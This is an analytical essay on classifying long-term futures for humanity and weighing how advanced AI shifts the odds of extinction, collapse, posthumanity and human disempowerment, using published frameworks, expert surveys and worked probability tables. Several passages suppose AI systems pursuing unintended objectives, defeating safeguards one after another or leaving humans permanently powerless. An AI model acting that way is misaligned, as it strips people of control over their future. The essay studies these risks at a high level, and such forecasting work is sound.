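If competition inevitably wins without a world government, strong coordination or a large defensive advantage, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are absent. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a world government, a 40% chance of strong coordination without one, and a 40% chance of a large defensive advantage without either. The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least about 22%. For that minimum to fall below 1% with three equal chances, each would have to be about 79%.

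This is a good argument against dismissing the possibility, but the 22% depends on the word "inevitably", and competition might be mild or its results might happen to suit people. The calculation could also be too optimistic, since a world government could exist and still fail to use its power.

Most evolutionary futures would probably be posthuman, because competitors have strong reasons to develop better technology. They might be good or bad, as Assadi's definition doesn't involve value. They differ from other futures in that nobody controls their direction, which a graph of capability can't show.

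### Slow decline and endless change

A slow decline is hard to place in the four families because they describe where humanity ends up, and a decline is a way of getting there. Bostrom notes that progress has stalled or reversed in many places for long periods. If the whole world lost 0.1% of its know-how each year, 37% would be left after 1,000 years and less than 0.01% after 10,000. People would eventually die out, settle at a low level or start to recover, which would put this future in one of the four families. A decline a hundred times slower would still be under way after 100,000 years, with 37% of the know-how left, so within Bostrom's horizon it fits none of them.

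In *Living with the Land*, a future described by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, high technology has passed its peak and about 400 million people live with simple tools. Their rituals discourage them from using anything more advanced. Haqq-Misra and colleagues class this world as collapsed, but its population is stable by the end of the 1,000 years they consider. If the world stayed that way, it would be a plateau in Bostrom's scheme.

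Values could also keep changing in a civilization that stayed posthuman. Suppose values could be counted, and each 30-year generation kept 99% of its parents' values. About 72% of today's values would remain after 1,000 years, and about 4% after 10,000. Each generation might approve of nearly everything its parents had done and still be horrified by its distant descendants.

Some such change has a direction. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) explores futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organization but gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which forms of life succeed. But a world authority strong enough to do this might also be strong enough to become a permanent tyranny. Assadi similarly warns that trying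 to stop values from eroding could increase other risks.

### How other classifications divide the future

Bostrom's 2002 categories draw on T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". They include bangs, which are sudden extinctions, and whimpers, in which a posthuman civilization gradually loses what people value, as well as crunches and shrieks. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) uses four other classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. These depend on whether humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest achievable. This is a much higher bar than the posthuman condition. A civilization that permanently stopped advancing once people lived for 600 years would be posthuman in the 2009 scheme but permanently stagnant in the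 2013 one.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He further divides dystopias into those nobody wants, those a small group forces on everyone else, and those most of the people living in them want. The last kind is easy to overlook because a population could be content, with no tyrant ruling it, and still have permanently given up something of enormous value.

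These lists by Bostrom and Ord cover only existential catastrophes, so they leave out a flourishing posthuman civilization. Baum and colleagues also cover good futures, with four types of trajectory: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical (expansion into space). A future can belong to more than one type, since a new technology could lead to either a catastrophe or the settlement of other planets. This overlap is realistic, but it means the four probabilities can add up to more than 100%. "Status quo" is also a loose term, since it could mean that civilization stays as it is, that it keeps growing at the same rate, or even that its growth keeps speeding up or slowing down as it does now.

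The futurist Jim Dator sorts images of the future into four types by how things change: growth, collapse, discipline (holding steady) and transformation. Haqq-Misra and colleagues use these types as labels, but sometimes need two for one world. They call a world under an autocrat "discipline/collapse", because control tightens while most people's lives get worse.

Their own ten scenarios come from a process of elimination. They combined 16 possible social orders, defined by scarcity, who rules and whether society is hierarchical, with 360 possible states of technology. This gave 5,760 worlds. An AI model, Claude, supplied arguments for and against combining particular features, and the researchers then decided which combinations were consistent. Only three of the 16 social orders survived:

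- scarcity, with one ruler and a hierarchy
- scarcity, with a few rulers and a hierarchy
- abundance, with power shared by all and no strong hierarchy

Every autocracy in the set of scenarios is short of resources, and every world of abundance shares power widely. A rich tyranny, one of the main things to fear from a government with superintelligence, was eliminated before the scenarios were written. The researchers also assumed that humans hadn't split into separate species. Their set is useful for imagining a wide range of worlds, but a future's absence from it is no evidence that the future is unlikely.

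| Classification | Types | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Bangs, crunches, shrieks, whimpers | How humanity loses its potential, and whether it becomes posthuman first |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization, subsequent ruination | Whether humanity reaches technological maturity, and what goes wrong |
| Ord | Extinction, unrecoverable collapse, unrecoverable dystopia | What remains after an existential catastrophe |
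| Baum and colleagues | Status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation, astronomical | The main change in civilization's course; types may overlap |
| Dator | Growth, collapse, discipline, transformation | The shape of change |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues | Ten scenarios | Scarcity, rulers, social structure and technology |

### Between worthless and ideal

Sorting futures into good and bad, instead of by capability, would work well if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to ideal, a claim called "Dichotomy". In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought considers several reasons to believe this claim and finds none of them strong enough.

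Any reasonably good civilization might keep improving until it was close to the best possible. Forethought's counterexample is an immortal dictator whom nobody can remove. The dictator might never find out what is good, or might find out and not care, so the resulting society could be anything from wonderful to terrible.

Another possible reason is that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones. Futures without that use would then be nearly worthless by comparison. But different groups may control different parts of space. If one group held 30% of all resources and used them in the best possible way, the future would have at least 30% of the greatest possible value, provided the other groups did nothing terrible. Individuals might also divide their own wealth between selfish and moral purposes, which would produce more futures of intermediate value.

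A third defense of Dichotomy is that value might have an upper limit that a fairly good future could almost reach. Dividing resources would then matter less, because a modest share might be enough. Forethought answers that this defense works only if the other groups don't create great suffering. If they do, and there is no limit to how bad things can get, the total could be anywhere from somewhat good to almost as bad as possible.

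The argument from divided resources is convincing as long as the division lasts. A group that starts with 10% of all resources and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest would have half after about 220 years and 99% after about 680. For a mixed future to stay mixed, groups would need secure borders or an agreement to limit growth, similar to the conditions Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future. Without them, the group that expanded fastest might end up with everything, which would be close to Dichotomy again.

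### A fifth family or a second axis

Adding "disempowerment" as a fifth family would make the danger harder to overlook, but it would make the classification less coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives posthumanity a 70% chance, and 25 of those 70 percentage points are for futures in which humans are powerless. A separate family would reduce the figure for posthumanity to 45%, though the forecast hasn't changed. "Posthumanity" would then mean a high level of capability with humans in charge, rather than just a level of capability. There would be equally good reason to give tyranny and competition their own families, and many futures would then belong to two or three families at once.

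Keeping the four families unchanged keeps the scheme simple, and the arguments about collapse, stagnation and permanence still apply. But posthumanity then covers such different futures that two people could both give it an 80% chance when one expects people to be free and have excellent medicine and the other expects them to be kept as pets.

The best choice is to keep the four families and add a second axis for who decides the future's course: people in general, a small group, AI systems that people can't control, or nobody. Ord divides dystopias in a similar way, but this axis also applies to good futures. If humanity divides into separate populations, each needs its own entry.

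| Future | Capability | Who decides its course |
|---|---|---|
| Rich but powerless humans | Probably posthumanity | AI systems or nobody |
| World tyranny that bans new technology | Plateau | A small group |
| World tyranny with superintelligence | Posthumanity | A small group |
| *Out of Eden* | Plateau on Earth, perhaps posthumanity in space | Each population for itself |
| Settlers who live only to expand | Posthumanity | Nobody |
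| Slow decline | Undecided until it stops | Any of the four |
| Endless change of values | Posthumanity | Any of the four, perhaps in turn |

The control axis leaves out how good life is, which people can't judge without first agreeing on what matters. Power is also harder to measure than life expectancy, and a country where citizens vote on the advice of AI systems could fall under two kinds of control. Dividing each of the three families with survivors into four kinds of control gives thirteen outcomes, including extinction, and nobody can estimate that many probabilities well. Most forecasters would do better to estimate only the two or three that matter for their question.

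Anyone who predicts a permanent posthuman tyranny needs an argument about the rulers as well as one about the technology. Suppose a posthuman civilization has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of losing its capability, and its ruling group has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing power. After 100,000 years, the civilization has a 90% chance of still being posthuman, but the chance that the same group has ruled throughout is only about 1 in 22,000.

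## Weighing how advanced AI changes the odds

A forecaster who has settled on a horizon, a boundary and a list of outcomes can start on the probabilities, and most of these now depend on advanced AI. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the horizon, and state what will count as posthuman.
2. Estimate the chance that somebody builds advanced AI before then.
3. Estimate the chance of each outcome if somebody does, and again if nobody does.
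4. Multiply each outcome's chance by the chance of its branch, and add the two results.
5. Change the inputs one at a time and see how far the totals move.

In this example the horizon is the year 3000 and the boundary is Bostrom's list. All the probabilities are invented.

| Humanity in the year 3000 | If AI is built (90%) | If not (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 10% | 2% | 9.2% |
| Alive but without power | 15% | 0% | 13.5% |
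| Posthuman, with humans in control | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| In collapse | 5% | 28% | 7.3% |
| On a plateau | 0% | 60% | 6% |

The total probability of extinction is 0.9 × 10% plus 0.1 × 2%, or 9.2%. The powerless survivors would probably live in a world of posthuman capability, so counting them brings posthumanity on Bostrom's graph to about 77.5%. "In collapse" means only that civilization has collapsed, or is still collapsing and recovering, in the year 3000.

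### Which input matters most

Each row below changes one input. The difference comes out of posthumanity in the first column, or out of the plateau in the second.

| Change | Extinct | Powerless | Posthuman | Collapse | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 13.5% | 64% | 7.3% | 6% |
| Chance of AI falls to 50% | 6% | 7.5% | 40% | 16.5% | 30% |
| Extinction if built: 1% | 1.1% | 13.5% | 72.1% | 7.3% | 6% |
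| Extinction if built: 40% | 36.2% | 13.5% | 37% | 7.3% | 6% |
| Powerless if built: 40% | 9.2% | 36% | 41.5% | 7.3% | 6% |
| Extinction if not built: 10% | 10% | 13.5% | 64% | 7.3% | 5.2% |

The total chance of extinction depends most on the chance of extinction if AI is built. Raising that input by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to the total, while raising the chance that AI is built by one point adds only 0.08. A fivefold increase in the risk of extinction without AI barely changes the total. The chance of a plateau depends mainly on the chance that AI is built, since in this example a plateau happens only if nobody builds it.

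The two columns don't measure the effect of building AI, though. Out of 100 histories, 10 have no advanced AI, and 2.8 of those 10 (28%) are in collapse. Perhaps in 2 of those 2.8, the collapse came first and prevented anyone from building AI. Of the other 8 histories without AI, 0.8 are in collapse, which is 10%. Somebody weighing a ban should use that 10%, because the 28% includes histories where collapse had already prevented AI.

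### Published estimates

The best-known older estimates are individual judgments and are now mostly of historical interest. Leslie and Bostrom made theirs before modern AI. In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization about an even chance of surviving the century. Ord's 2020 estimate of one in six included one in ten for AI alone.

Researchers now survey many people on the same question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published answers that 2,778 AI researchers had given in 2023. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues consulted 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. The newest panel figures on catastrophe come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), with forecasts experts made between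 May 19 and June 10, 2026. The report distinguishes slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, from rapid progress, where it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Source and year of the answers | Event | Horizon | Method | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, 1996 | Humanity doesn't survive | 500 years | One person's judgment | 30% |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential disaster | Unclear | One person's judgment | At least 25% |
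| Rees, 2003 | Civilization doesn't survive | 2100 | One person's judgment | About 50% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | A century | One person's judgment | 1 in 6 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment from AI | None in the main version | Survey, median | 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 5 years | Three-round panel, mean | 21.5% |
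| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Expert panel, median | 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |

Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% is high next to the other estimates, but it uses a much lower threshold for catastrophe, either a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so the figure tells us very little about the risk of extinction. Even the panel's threshold of 10% of humanity falls far short of extinction.

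The best recent source on the chance that people build advanced AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from April and May 2026. Its forecasts concern AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it came, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The 90% in the worked example is higher because it covers nine more centuries.

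Politics could lower that figure. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that over half of surveyed AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The June panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. But restricting one release would fall far short of preventing advanced AI for a thousand years.

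Some individuals are much more worried than the panels. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going very badly wrong on the scale of civilization at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites both estimates. In September 2026 an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. For comparison, the median expert in June gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, even with rapid progress. Also in September, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted the researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful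 risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is a serious warning, but it has no number to use in a calculation.

None of the surveys in the table gives a separate figure for powerless survival or for posthumanity. The June panel's forecast about tyranny comes closest to powerless survival. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. For posthumanity, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports an expected ten-year gain in life expectancy, which would leave people more than 400 years short of Bostrom's threshold. No survey therefore supports the 15% and 70% in the worked example.

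### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

In a 2022 tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave 3%, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%.

More discussion didn't settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how, in April and May 2023, the organizers brought together eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project. The worried group still ended at a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptics at 0.12%.

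Selection probably explains part of the gap, since people who already fear AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. The two groups may also start from different questions. A good forecaster usually asks first how often something similar has happened, and human extinction never has, while a specialist asks what the technology could do. Neither approach has been tested on an event like extinction, and superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolved within a few years.

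By 2026, superforecasters and experts were close on several questions. Superforecasters also put the probability of the professional-level AI described above at 80%, with a median date of 2047. They were more confident than experts (70% against 62%) that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Forecasters in the June panel still disagreed about whether harm would reach a tenth of humanity, because some expected earlier accidents to lead to protective laws.

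### How much these numbers are worth

Small changes in wording change people's estimates of the risk from AI. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 47% of one group gave more than a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. A second group considered only cases where humans had failed to control AI, and 51% gave more than a 10% chance, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. The four-point difference may be chance, but Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked.

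Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a talk at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers from 241 models, but these don't avoid the problem, because models learn from what people write and their agreement with people therefore adds little evidence.

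Some evidence suggests that people can forecast AI progress over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Three-quarters of those forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, but nobody can check those estimates yet. Even well-informed people keep revising their forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows members of the AI Futures Project moving their timelines later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

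These surveys are more useful for choosing the range of inputs in step five than for supplying a median in step three. A forecaster could reasonably try any probability from 0.4% to 20% for extinction if AI is built, and see which conclusions still hold.

### Separate routes to separate outcomes

"Extinction or disempowerment" is a poor thing to estimate because the two can happen in such different ways. In their October 2026 paper on how AI could eliminate humanity, Sienicki and Sienicki analyze extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment separately. The trouble can start in several ways:

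- An AI system acts on objectives that differ from what people intended.
- A person uses an obedient system to do harm.
- An organization divides responsibility so badly that nobody stops a dangerous use.
- Competitors cut back on safety because they expect their rivals to.

None of these requires the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone.

Harm from AI would cause extinction only if it spread around the world, people failed to stop it, and every surviving group died out. If some groups survived, the collapse would be irreversible only if they permanently lost the ability to rebuild. AI could make a collapse more likely if electricity, water and finance all relied on similar models, because one flaw could then disable them together. A failure in one system could also cause others to fail. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster, because people can lose control gradually.

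Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a sum:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Here Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes after a catastrophe. The paper gives no numbers. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% and Q were 95%, the first part of the total, the chance that a catastrophe happens and leads to one of those outcomes, would be 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment added 9%, the total would be 9.5%, and a program that halved the risk of catastrophe would lower that total by only 0.25 percentage points.

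Breaking the question into steps like this lets people check each one and keeps them from treating evidence for the first step as evidence for the last. It can also make the danger look too small. If six steps each have a 50% chance, the chance of all six is about 1.6% only if the steps are independent. A single cause, such as an AI system able to defeat one safeguard after another, could make all six likely at once.

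### One-off risk and yearly risk

Some of AI's danger may come all at once, when people first build superintelligence. The risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war, accumulates for as long as they exist. Bostrom compares the first kind of risk to the risk of surgery and the second to the daily risk of leaving the disease untreated.

Suppose the yearly extinction risk is 0.1% without AI, and that AI brings a one-off risk of 10% and then, if all goes well, cuts the yearly risk to 0.01%. Humanity's chance of surviving to 2100 is then 93% without AI and 89% with it. The chances become equal after about 117 years, and by the year 3000 they are 38% without AI and 82% with it.

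On these numbers, AI makes extinction more likely before the 2140s and less likely afterwards, though nothing about the technology changes at that date. Most of the surveys stop at 2100, so they can include nearly all of a one-off danger but very little of the later protection, which is a reason not to use a 2100 figure for Bostrom's much longer horizon. But the protection is a guess. If every new generation of AI brought new dangers, the risk would recur and the lines might never cross.

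The same distinction affects when to build advanced AI. Bostrom cites a model by Binder in which the best time to build is when the proportional yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly background risk. If the one-off risk starts at 10% and falls by 5% of its value each year, and the background risk is again 0.1%, the best wait is about 32 years. Humanity then has a 95% chance of surviving both the wait and the transition, compared with 90% if it builds immediately or waits a century. With a background risk ten times lower, the best wait is about 77 years.

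### Nuclear, biological and cyber risk

AI also changes dangers that existed before it. In a nuclear crisis, faster analysis could help leaders recognize a false alarm, but automation could leave them less time to check it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that automated systems on both sides reacting to each other, frightened people and poor information could together lead to a war without any AI deciding to start one. Bostrom hopes that aligned superintelligence would help countries coordinate to avoid war. It might, but automation could shorten decision times years before such a system exists.

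How much AI raises the risk from biological weapons depends on how much it adds to what people could already do. Researchers can test this by comparing people who have AI with similar people who have only ordinary tools. An AI's good score on written questions isn't enough evidence, because laboratory work requires skills that those questions don't test. The same AI abilities could speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, but defense is harder because defenders have to protect billions of people, while an attacker may need only one release.

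AI helps both attackers and defenders in computer security. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. The median expert in the June panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Fraud on that scale wouldn't bring down civilization, but an attack that disabled power or communications across whole continents might, if repairs took long enough.

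The panel's answers also give no sign that these experts expect rapid AI progress to make humanity safer from other dangers this century. With rapid progress, they put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, of which AI accounts for 10 points. With slow progress, AI accounts for 2 points, or about 30% of the total, which puts the total near 7%. That leaves about 5% for everything else in both cases. This comparison is rough because medians don't subtract exactly and a plague designed with AI would presumably count as AI-related.

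### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI is something like a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They separate three stages, which Jotwell illustrates with legal software. A company creates a better language model (invention), somebody turns it into a research tool for lawyers (innovation), and law firms gradually adopt it (diffusion). Most of what people have seen from generative AI is invention, and diffusion depends on slow social processes that a better model doesn't necessarily speed up.

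If they are right, society has time to notice problems and adapt, which it lacks in both the gradual disempowerment and sudden takeover scenarios. The June panel's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times lower in its slow-progress scenario, which gives some idea of how much slower progress would help.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose that developers measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged. A company can't hand its accounts to a system that is usually right but fails unpredictably. The estimate that AI speeds up engineering at AI companies far more than it speeds up overall AI progress fits the same pattern.

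The evidence about capability points the other way. In the spring panel, experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI has also begun to produce large amounts of new mathematics, and it does a growing share of AI research, where AI companies can use their own inventions at once, without waiting for law firms.

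Experts disagree about how far the comparison with electricity will hold. The spring panel used statistician Nate Silver's scale of technological importance, on which electricity is at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040 and another 35% that it would go higher. The experts and the superforecasters had both raised their forecasts since the previous summer.

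*AI is not normal technology*, a critique from 2026, suggests that people believe AI is a normal technology mainly because they would like it to be true. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better point in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they find it strange that many readers adopted their view after one disappointing product, GPT-5. By the same reasoning, one impressive model in 2026 shouldn't persuade everyone to abandon that view, though a run of them across mathematics, software and AI research is much harder to dismiss.

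Their forecast is about the foreseeable future, so it has little bearing on whether somebody builds advanced AI before the year 3000. A fifty-year delay would hardly change the chance of that, but it would give people more time to prepare. A forecaster who finds the view convincing should therefore keep the worked example's 90% chance that advanced AI is built and lower the estimates of what could go wrong if it is. Halving both the 10% for extinction and the 15% for powerlessness lowers the totals to 4.7% and 6.75%, and raises posthumanity with humans in control from 64% to about 75%.
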